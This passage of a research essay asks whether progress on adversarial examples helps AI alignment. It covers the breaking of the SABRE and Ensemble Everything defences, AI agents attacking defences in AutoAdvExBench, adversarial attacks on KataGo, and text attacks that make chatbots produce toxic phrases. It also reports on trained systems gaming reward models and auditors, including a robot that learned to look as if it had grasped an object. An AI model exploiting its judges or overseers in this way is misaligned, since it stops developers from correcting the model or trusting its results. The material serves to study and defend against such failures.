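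Carlini presented a defence that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, had accepted that year. The defended model classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. When he ran the designers' own attack on part of the dataset, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack is supposed to lower accuracy, so he reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

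Carlini did not name the defence in his talk, but the details match SABRE, which he had been taking apart since May. SABRE processes an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its designers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke four versions of the code:

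- In the original version, the test code replaced SABRE's useful gradient with a worse one. Carlini changed one line to restore the real gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.
- The designers then added a rounding step that the published paper had not described. Their function for computing its gradient had a bug, and the gradient pointed away from adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini used BPDA to get round the bug, and every attack on his CIFAR-10 model succeeded.
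- The third version rounded the inputs without any smoothing, so the gradient was zero and the model appeared to keep 90% accuracy. He left the rounding out during the attack, and accuracy fell to 0%.
- The fourth version had no rounding, and attacking it raised its accuracy to 100%. Adding a minus sign to the attack's step size reduced accuracy to 4%, less than half of what random guessing would achieve.

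Carlini himself introduced the demonstration as a single anecdote, and he had picked an easy target, so we can't infer from SABRE how many defences published in 2024 were broken. But it shows that the failures of 2018 were still getting through peer review six years later, even after several detailed guides on how to avoid them.

A careful reader could also have seen the problem without running any code. The paper reported about 93% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5 (ε = 0.5) on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attack can turn every image into the same grey square, so no model could do better than guessing. The paper also reported that accuracy on a dataset of speech recordings rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% with one.

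### Defences that have held up

Someone could fairly object that we should judge the field by its best work, because a few approaches have survived years of attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) name adversarial training and two kinds of certified defence, and consider practically everything else to have failed.

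Adversarial training has lasted because it changes where a network's errors are rather than how hard they are to find. Different attacks tend to give similar measurements of how well it works. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested networks from several kinds of adversarial training with an attack derived from a different formulation of the problem. Thirty steps of this attack gave almost the same results as AutoAttack, the standard test. If adversarial training only made adversarial examples harder to find, we would expect a new attack to find many that AutoAttack had missed.

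Certified defences don't depend on attacks at all. They use a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the norm ball can change the answer. For the linear model above, the proof takes one line. The attacker can lower the score by at most 3,072 × 0.01 × ε, so an image that scores 0.9 is safe if

$$30.72\,\varepsilon < 0.9, \quad \text{or} \quad \varepsilon < 0.0293 \approx \frac{7.5}{255}$$

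We can therefore certify this image at ε = 7/255 but not at 8/255. For a deep network the exact worst case is too hard to compute, so the proof uses a bound that is easier to compute but may be too pessimistic to certify some safe images. The share of images that a researcher can certify is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

The other certified approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes a vote. A small perturbation can shift the vote only a little, so a large enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that no such perturbation will change the answer. The drawback is that the model often has to run about 1,000 times to classify one image.

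A mistake in the mathematics or the code can invalidate a proof of robustness, but gradient masking cannot. The 2018 study left out certified defences for this reason, so its results are not evidence against them.

#### A standard test

AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard, both from 2020, addressed another part of the problem, that every paper used its own attack. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs and so can find adversarial examples when gradient masking defeats the other three. Running all four makes it much harder to choose a weak attack, even by accident.

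But AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack, because it attacks every defence in the same way. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a voting rule called CrossMax. The defence looked unusually promising. Without adversarial training, it kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and attacks of unlimited size produced images that looked like the target class, as they do with genuinely robust models.

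Zhang and colleagues first ran two existing checks. They plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. They also rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found only 60% of these examples, so it was too weak to show that the real defence had none.

They then built an adaptive attack in stages, starting from the 61.8% accuracy that AutoAttack had left:

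| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same attack, built on a copy that averages the votes instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| With the gradient averaged over many random runs | 27.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The tests used only 100 images, so each figure could be off by a few points, but that hardly matters for a fifty-point drop.

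The attackers also made a mistake. Their code measured each stage of an attack from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so an early version of their report described attacks with perturbations up to ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues fixed it and began saving the altered images so that a separate program could check them.

A successful attack is easy to verify because anyone can measure how far the altered image is from the original and see how the model classifies it. The designer of an uncertified defence has to persuade people that the model will not misclassify any slightly altered image, and has no comparable evidence to show them.

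### Whether progress has stopped

The leaderboard lets us follow the best defences over time. In his talk, Carlini said that progress on CIFAR-10 had looked roughly linear up to 2020. If that trend had continued, he said, robust accuracy would have reached about 90% by 2024, but it "plateaued" instead.

The table gives the main results at ε = 8/255. The 2017 figure is from Mądry and colleagues. RobustBench's software documentation gives the 2019 figure, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a study of automated testing, lists the 2020 figure. Bartoldson and colleagues report the next three figures, and Bunzel reports the last.

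| Date | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 45.8% | Adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled images |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | Larger network |
| 2023 | 70.69% | Better synthetic training images |
| 2023 | 71.07% | Altered network design |
| April 2024 | 74% | 300 million synthetic images |
| June 2024 | 75.28% | MeanSparse, an addition to a trained network |

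Robust accuracy rose by 20 points between mid-2017 and October 2020, or about 6 points a year. At that pace it would have reached 88% by the time of the talk, close to Carlini's 90%. The 2017 figure was measured with twenty steps of PGD, and AutoAttack might have lowered it, so the early gains may have been slightly larger. Over the next three years and eight months, robust accuracy kept rising but at less than half the earlier pace, gaining 9.4 points, or about 2.6 points a year. Nearly half of that gain came in the last few months before the talk, so progress would have looked slower on a leaderboard that still showed 71%.

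The claim has held up better since then, as the record has risen by little more than a point in two years, if at all. In July 2026, Bunzel still gave 75.28% as the leaderboard's best result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) instead ranks the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first, but that model also dates from 2024. Other researchers reported 76.63% in 2026, but that figure is not directly comparable.

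The flat line may partly reflect a lack of interest. All 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's survey of this category date from 2024 or earlier, and the record can't improve if researchers have stopped submitting models. The leaderboard doesn't show how much better a model could be if people were still trying as hard as they were in 2020.

The top entry comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which describes an operation that blocks small variations in a network's internal values around their average. This is meant to remove information that attackers use, but it also makes the network's response flat wherever it applies, as rounding did in the linear example. The result may still be right, because the underlying network had adversarial training and AutoAttack includes an attack that works without gradients, but the flat response makes an adaptive attack especially worthwhile. The outcome would matter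 little, because the network that MeanSparse improved on was already at about 74%.

#### What more computing power would buy

Most of the gains in the table came from larger networks and more training images, so it is natural to ask how far the same approach could go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and varied the quality of the images too. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For images of perfect quality it is

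$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, *E*, is the loss that would remain however large they became. For images of lower quality, both *B* and *E* change.

Using the formula, the researchers matched the previous record with 20% less training computation. With the same amount of computation as before, they gained a point using a network a third of the size. But when they converted the predicted loss into accuracy, the predicted gains slowed and accuracy levelled off near 90%, about the same as their estimate for people.

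Getting close to that limit would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors then available. The 74% model took just over 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so gaining the remaining 15 points or so would take nearly a billion times as much computation.

The exact number is uncertain. The formula correctly predicted results for image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it, but those experiments used far fewer than 10<sup>30</sup> operations. The forecast also applies only to this way of training, and a better method could have a different curve. A safer conclusion, which supports Carlini, is that without a new idea, small gains will require rapidly increasing amounts of computing power.

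### Whether automated attacks could end the cycle

In a talk, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence against adversarial examples worked. There are not enough people like him to check every paper, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Five years later, Carlini and Tramèr helped build a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can carry out such attacks.

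The benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, gives an agent the paper that describes a defence and the code that implements it. The agent has to write a program that produces adversarial examples against the defence. The score is easy to check and hard to dispute because it depends only on how often the defended model is wrong on the altered images. The task is also real research, since an agent that did it well would produce the kind of result that Carlini had been publishing for years.

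Many published defences are hard to check because their code is hard to run. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers that proposed sufficiently different defences and came with code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions, and they ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They also included 24 tidy versions of published defences from a Google course that teaches people how to attack them.

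In the 2025 ICML version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues reported that their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. The two models did about equally well on the exercises, at 79% and 75%. Anyone who tested them only on the exercises would therefore have missed the large gap between them on untidy research code.

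Breaking a defence's implementation in the benchmark does not always refute the published defence, because some implementations are simplified or use poor settings. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much in the first version of the experiments.

The 37% score is more than a year old, and no newer one appears to have been published. The public record of individual attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude Sonnet 3.7. AI agents have since improved greatly at programming and research, so we should treat 37% as a minimum for what they could do now. They can also invent attacks. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had an agent develop new methods for attacking language models. These succeeded up to 40% of the time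 against one model, compared with at most 10% for existing methods.

Simpler tools can catch some of the mistakes. Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist from an earlier guide to evaluation and pictures of pages from the SABRE paper, and asked what looked suspicious. It identified the impossible accuracy at ε = 0.5 and the speech model that improved under attack. *Auto-ART* includes an automatic check for gradient masking that flagged 11 of 12 known cases. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%, and the check may still miss new kinds of masking.

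Automated attacks could plausibly stop conferences from accepting defences that someone breaks a few weeks later by changing one line of code. A conference could run an attack agent on every submission, or the designers could run one before submitting. Most of the broken defences described here would probably have failed such a test, since the attacks that beat them used known techniques and often very little code.

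An agent's failure to break a defence would be harder to interpret than a success. If agents break 37% of defences, the other 63% have not been shown to work, and even a much stronger agent might miss an attack that a person or a later agent would find. Designers would also start adjusting their defences until the standard agent failed to break them. Some earlier defences did well against AutoAttack but failed against attacks designed for them. A defence would be much less likely to pass by accident against agents that adapt to it than against a fixed test. But the agents' attacks would still give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and finding broken defences faster would not by itself produce one that works.

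## Whether progress on adversarial examples would be progress on alignment

A classifier that nobody could fool within the norm ball would be a major advance in machine learning, but it would help with alignment only if the same methods also helped stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers disagree about how closely the two problems are connected, partly because they have different kinds of robustness in mind.

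### What an adversary reveals about accidents

Alignment researchers want models that behave well in the worst case, not just on ordinary inputs. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he studied attacks because a model that withstands a determined adversary will not misbehave by chance either.

Testing against an adversary can rule out accidents only if the adversary is free to choose any situation that chance might produce. An attacker confined to norm balls around CIFAR-10 photographs can't show the model a new kind of photograph, but ordinary users will. The adversary also has to search well, and stronger attacks have often broken defences that survived weaker ones. So even perfect robust accuracy would not rule out accidents. Resistance to a strong attacker with no such limits would come much closer to doing so.

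A model that an attacker can fool may still never fail by chance, so a lack of robustness matters for alignment mainly when some process, such as training, can search for inputs that make the model fail.

### Judges that a trained system can fool

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety non-profit FAR AI, argues that adversarial examples and alignment are closely linked because most alignment methods use a helper model to train or check the main one. In the most common method, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, training will push the main model towards them. This can happen even if nobody intends an attack and the main model isn't clever, because gradient descent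 searches for whatever scores highly.

Reward models for language already give high scores to some gibberish, so developers add a penalty that keeps the main model close to its starting point. People can correct a reward model during training, but the main model may find new errors faster than they can fix them, or it may learn to fool people as well. One system, for example, learned to look as if it had grasped an object when it had not.

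Amodei and colleagues had made the same point in 2016 about a cleaning robot and its reward. FAR AI applied it to most of the leading alignment proposals and gave its own subjective estimates of the risk:

| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge alone) | Medium | High | High |
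| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (copies of an imitating model work together, and a new model learns to imitate the group) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing a model with testing or transparency tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is safer because the model is trained to match examples rather than to maximise a score, but its performance is limited to roughly human level. Audits are safer because their results do not feed directly into training. That protection weakens if a company responds to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again, since each retry is another chance to produce a model that passes by fooling the auditor.

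FAR AI worries less about outsiders fooling an aligned main system than about the main system becoming misaligned by exploiting the helper systems that judge it. Developers could keep outsiders away by training on an isolated network, but the helpers would still have to interact with the main system.

The argument also sets a lower bar than robust accuracy does. FAR AI would consider the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Its example is a self-driving car that earns 1 point for arriving, loses 10 for crashing, and wrongly earns 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time but could not make the car crash. Even by this standard, FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms the world economy, a 45% chance that it would be solved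 afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether models stop being so easy to fool once they are good enough at their task, because the best programs are far stronger than any person and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its strength depends on how many positions it visits before each move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

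The researchers trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computers. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

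They trained a second adversary against the patched program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games against KataGo at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move. The adversary isn't good at Go, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

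Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited the flaw, which a program trained to beat KataGo found reliably. So a system's clean record in normal use is weak evidence that it will hold up once something starts optimising against it.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that showed the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from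 small patches, with a vision transformer, whose different design might not share the flaw. The table shows how new attackers did. The 27% figure comes from FAR AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 42% at 65,536 visits |
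| The same defence, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences made attacks harder. The final attacker in the nine-round experiment needed 26% as much computation as the defender. A separate attacker needed less than 5%, but it was almost useless when the defender searched more deeply. However, each defence worked well only against attacks the program had already faced. Slight changes to the shape of the ring, which a human player would handle easily, were enough to beat it.

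*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a discussion of the early defeats, suggested that KataGo might be nearly right, with one or two bugs that more training would remove, or that there might always be another exploit to find. The later results don't fully fit either possibility. Most of the new attacks used the same kind of ring, which suggests one deep flaw. But training on thousands of examples did not fix it, and Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

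These results support FAR AI's premise that skill does not make a program robust, at least for programs that learn by playing themselves. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The results are evidence of a link between alignment and adversarial examples in the broad sense, but they provide little evidence about norm balls, because the adversary could make any legal move.

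### Optimisation without an adversary

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, thinks the link between adversarial examples and alignment is little more than an analogy. Alignment researchers often compare adversarial examples with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once someone optimises for it. Maxwell objects that Goodhart's law doesn't involve anyone trying to pick an input that the system gets wrong. An AI system picks the option it rates most highly, which may be a mistake, but he sees little in common between the two problems beyond the fact that models make errors. He adds that we seldom face only two options, one of which an enemy has chosen to deceive us.

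The usual reply is that a search for high scores is also a search for errors that raise the score. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* makes this point about any powerful system that optimises an imperfect measure of what people value. But suppose a system chooses among 1,000 options and scores each by its true value plus an error, where the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top score will be about 4.6 on average, and half of that will be error. The system does select for errors, but its choice is still 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical option. An adversary who picked the most overrated option would find one with an error of about 3.2 and an average true value of zero. In this case Maxwell is right that the two searches are quite different.

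Suppose that one option in 1,000 also has a flaw that adds 10 to its score. The system will almost always choose such an option if it finds one. The chance of finding one is 1% in a search of 10 options, 63% in a search of 1,000, and more than 99.9% in a search of 10,000. A system that searches enough options will therefore choose much the same ones as an adversary would, even without any adversarial intent.

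Neural networks do make errors of this second kind, as Carlini's cat showed. Sören Mind (2017), commenting on the conditions for Goodhart's curse, concluded that an AI system acting to maximise a neural network's estimate faces "the standard problem of adversarial examples". The remaining difference is that an image attacker can set every pixel, while a system acting in the world can bring about only some situations, so the network's errors matter only if they occur in those situations.

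#### Perfect accuracy

Maxwell's other objection is that the problem may be too big to be useful. Suppose your model is 99% accurate and mine is 99.9% accurate, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. I can search for inputs on which the models disagree. The chances of the two kinds of disagreement are

$$P(\text{only yours errs}) = 0.01 \times 0.999 = 0.00999$$

$$P(\text{only mine errs}) = 0.001 \times 0.99 = 0.00099$$

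The models disagree on about 1.1% of inputs, and in 91% of those cases mine is right, which gives me an input that fools your model. You could stop me only if your model made no errors, so Maxwell thinks that solving adversarial examples completely would be rather like solving artificial intelligence.

The commenter Gurkenglas replied that either the argument or its assumption of independent errors "proves too much", giving the example of a detector that mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats. The detector is imperfect, but the close-ups are not adversarial examples because they are far from any likely starting image. Maxwell answered that he was using Goodfellow's broad definition of adversarial examples.

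The assumption of independence doesn't matter, because my model is right in exactly 10 of 11 disagreements if the two models never err on the same input, and in a larger share if their errors overlap. The dispute is about definitions. Gurkenglas is right under the narrow definition, because a model could resist every small perturbation of the images it handles correctly and still make ordinary mistakes. Maxwell is right under the broad definition, but then most of the work on norm balls addresses only a small part of the problem. Maxwell's conclusion doesn't follow under FAR AI's less demanding standard, because a system can make many errors without any of them being catastrophic.

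Maxwell proposed a contest closer to what he thought alignment requires. A program would receive examples of an unknown function, then propose the input with the highest value from a region with few or no examples. Most inputs would have negative values, and the program could give no answer and score zero. The organisers could add noise to the examples to imitate mistakes people make when telling an AI system what they want.

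#### Visible and invisible errors

Alex Ray recalls whole rooms of research posters on norm-ball attacks and training, and thinks nearly all their claims to help with safety or alignment were wrong. His main objection is that adversarial training, if it works, removes the errors a team can see and leaves the ones nobody can see, while the model has become more capable in the meantime. He also suspects, in what he calls a wild conjecture, that training against one kind of attack creates weaknesses to others.

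The Go results support the first part of this, since KataGo stopped losing to the attack its developer knew about but kept losing to variants. The claim about capability fits image classifiers less well, because adversarial training usually lowers their accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ray accepts that adversarial training might eventually produce a model nobody can exploit, if the adversary is strong enough and has a wide enough choice of inputs. He says he would change his mind if measurements showed adversarial examples becoming rarer overall.

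Adversarial training is also difficult to apply to human values because it needs a list of what the attacker may do and a correct label for every attacked input. The norm ball provides both for images, but developers have no similar way to determine how good an unfamiliar situation would be, and people asked to judge it might be wrong.

### Whether robustness carries over

If training against one kind of change also protected a model against others, the narrowness of norm balls would matter less. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared small networks trained on MNIST digits. One attack was the fast gradient sign method. A gentler one scaled the gradient so that only the most affected pixel changed by the full ε. At the largest ε, the fast gradient sign method cut accuracy by 86 points for an ordinary network, 72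 points for a network trained on the gentler attack, and 33 points for a network trained on the fast gradient sign method itself.

So even though the two attacks were built from the same gradient, training against one gave little protection against the other in that direction. The gentler training did have some internal effect, as the first attack shifted the network's representation of an image about 28% less than in an ordinary network. The networks were tiny and trained on only 1,000 images each, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the results are consistent with those of the MNIST defence that resisted small perturbations and failed on every cluttered background. FAR AI also cites 2019 work by Tramèr and others in which increasing robustness to one type of change reduced robustness to another.

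There is better evidence that robust models respond to images somewhat more as people do. Researchers have found that images designed to change a robust network's output also tend to change what people report seeing, and can influence activity in monkeys' brains. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the most robust classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels.

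Four classifiers were compared in pairs, using pictures made so that the two would give opposite answers. Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of its pictures. One classifier in each pair had to agree with each person, so the average had to be about 50%, the same as guessing. The scores do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. On the same pictures, the majority view of other people predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

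Robustness therefore appears to bring models part of the way towards human judgement. Earlier work used the same method on simpler images and found that when a robust model and an ordinary one gave different answers, people usually agreed with the robust one. But the models still did much worse than people on pictures that most people could sort with little trouble.

### Adversarial examples as misaligned perception

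Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, go further than an analogy. They argue that adversarial examples exist because networks and people disagree about an enormous number of images. For each class *c*, they define a network's perceptual manifold as the set of all images that it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence:

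$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here *D* is the number of colour values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample from this set, the researchers start with random noise, follow the gradient towards the class, and stop when the network's confidence passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

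where λ<sub>j</sub> is the variance of the samples along the *j*-th of *D* perpendicular directions. If they spread equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, *d* is 20.

| Images | Participation ratio | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| An ordinary network's set for one class | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
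| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| An ordinary ImageNet network's set for one class | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the researchers call the mismatch exponential. Most images in an ordinary network's "cat" set look like noise to people, and the same was true of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Its set for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

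The proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that a set which extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. A short step from any photograph of a dog will then lead into the "cat" set. To illustrate this, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the set with a random ellipsoid of dimension *d*. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 at low dimensions to about 50 when it filled the space. That is still too far for the usual attack, which can cover a squared distance of at most

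$$3072 \times \left(\frac{8}{255}\right)^2 \approx 3.0$$

The toy model therefore explains why the set gets closer as the dimension rises, but not why such small perturbations succeed. In real networks, the measured distance to the set did fall towards zero as the dimension rose.

The theory predicts that more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension, and this held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, every class had a participation ratio of at least 1,397 and the samples looked like noise. In another with 71%, three classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and their samples were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse.

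The method may produce part of this striking correlation. An ordinary network becomes confident after a small step away from the starting noise, so its samples remain almost pure noise, which spreads in every direction. A robust network needs a longer step, which leaves a clearer pattern in its samples. The participation ratio may therefore partly measure how easily the network changes its answer, which robust accuracy already measures. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60–70% confident even about photographs they classify correctly.

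The human side of the comparison is weaker still, because it includes only photographs from a dataset rather than every image that people would call a dog. People recognise dogs in drawings, in odd colours and through a lot of noise, so their set must be far larger than the photographs suggest. The study included no network trained directly to shrink its sets, so cause and effect remain unresolved outside the toy model. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) emphasises the number of inputs instead. On one of its datasets, the average squared change needed to fool a network fell about fifteenfold from the lowest image resolution to the highest. Training might reduce the dimension of a network's sets, but it can't change an image's resolution.

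Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment, much as Fort had argued that researchers should solve vision first. But they measured what networks perceive, and a system that recognised every dog correctly could still have the wrong goals.

### Avoiding the problem or tolerating it

Carlini and FAR AI both expect adversarial examples to persist, but they give different advice. Carlini told alignment researchers to make sure the adversarial example problem isn't part of the problem they choose, because "if it is, you're going to lose". His main evidence was the slow progress in robust accuracy. He said there were many ways to choose a different problem but did not describe any.

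FAR AI thinks a solution to reward hacking could probably be turned into a solution to many other robustness problems. If so, Carlini's warning applies to the goal of building a reward model that stays accurate however hard another system optimises against it.

FAR AI would rather design alignment methods that still work when some of the models in them can be fooled. It compares this with computer security, where engineers fix bugs but also limit what each program can do, so that one bug does less damage. Its suggestions include:

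- keeping the main system from querying the models that audit it;
- using several auditors that work in different ways, so that one attack is less likely to fool them all;
- starting from a model that imitates people and optimising it only a little;
- returning the main system to an earlier version from time to time and training it again with the improved judge, which then only has to avoid falling for the same trick twice.

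The third suggestion follows from the calculation above, in which a search of 10 options encountered a serious flaw 1% of the time and a search of 10,000 almost always did. Searching fewer options also means the system finds fewer of the really good ones. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so using several auditors is less safe than it sounds.

Some evidence for this approach comes from AI agents that read documents in which an attacker may have hidden instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each defence, found that the two most robust defences restrict where an agent may get the details of an action, such as the address for an email. Defences that try to recognise malicious text did less well. A rule about where an address may come from is easy to state and enforce, but nobody has an equally simple rule for whether an answer is honest, so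 part of an alignment method will probably still depend on a model's judgement.

The two pieces of advice are compatible, and tolerating vulnerable models is one way to follow Carlini's advice. Neither makes improving robust accuracy a priority for alignment. FAR AI welcomed further work on defences but thought the area was crowded, and recommended studying realistic attackers and more capable systems rather than small perturbations.

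### A test of the link

The most direct test would be to train several reward models that are equally accurate on ordinary answers but differ in how well they resist small perturbations. Researchers would then train the same main model against each one, with the same amount of optimisation, and have people rate the results without knowing which reward model had been used. If training against the more robust reward models kept improving the human ratings for longer before they diverged from the reward scores, progress on norm balls would be progress on at least one part of alignment. If robustness made no difference, Maxwell and Ray would be right about most of the existing work.

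The experiment should also include judges trained to resist unrestricted attacks. FAR AI's argument would still stand if those judges held up better and the norm-ball judges did not, since it never depended on small perturbations. It would be seriously weakened if neither kind of judge held up better.

A judge that is robust enough today might not remain so as systems improve. FAR AI therefore proposed measuring how quickly robustness and ordinary ability each grow with larger models and more data. If ability grows faster, each generation of the main system will find its judge's errors more easily.

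## Whether research on language models is repeating the pattern

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and users soon found ways to talk the models out of refusing. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether a harmless model would stay harmless when an attacker computed the worst possible input, as attackers had done with images for ten years.

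The researchers used two existing attacks on text, ARCA and GBDA, to choose up to thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) in a user's message that would make the model produce a particular toxic phrase. ARCA, the stronger attack, succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, which had not been trained to refuse anything. It succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid harmful output.

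This could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues put up to a million different contexts in front of a short text such as "Barack" and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. It almost always wrote "Obama", but in a few contexts it wrote something else, such as a closing bracket. For each rare continuation, they tested whether an attack could find a context that produced it, knowing from their brute-force search that one existed. ARCA passed 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to choose, they still passed only 30.6% and 9.5%, so their failure against Vicuna was hardly evidence that it was robust.

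Text is hard to attack because words are discrete. An attacker can change an image slightly by following a gradient, but can't change a word slightly, so the gradient is a much poorer guide. This makes text hard to search even though there are fewer possibilities to search through. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 10<sup>141</sup> ways to fill thirty places, while the norm ball of radius 8/255 around one CIFAR-10 photograph contains up to 10<sup>3780</sup> images.

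Some language models also accept images. Carlini and colleagues used the old method, PGD, to get every such model they tested to produce the toxic phrases on every attempt. They conjectured that a better text attack would do the same. In July 2023 another team published GCG, an attack that searches for strings of text that get a model to comply. The strings often worked on other models too.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

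Carlini also co-wrote *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that first appeared in 2025. It argues that researchers left the problem of small perturbations unsolved and moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, such as jailbreaks and unlearning (making a trained model forget something).

| | Small changes to images | Jailbreaks | Unlearning |
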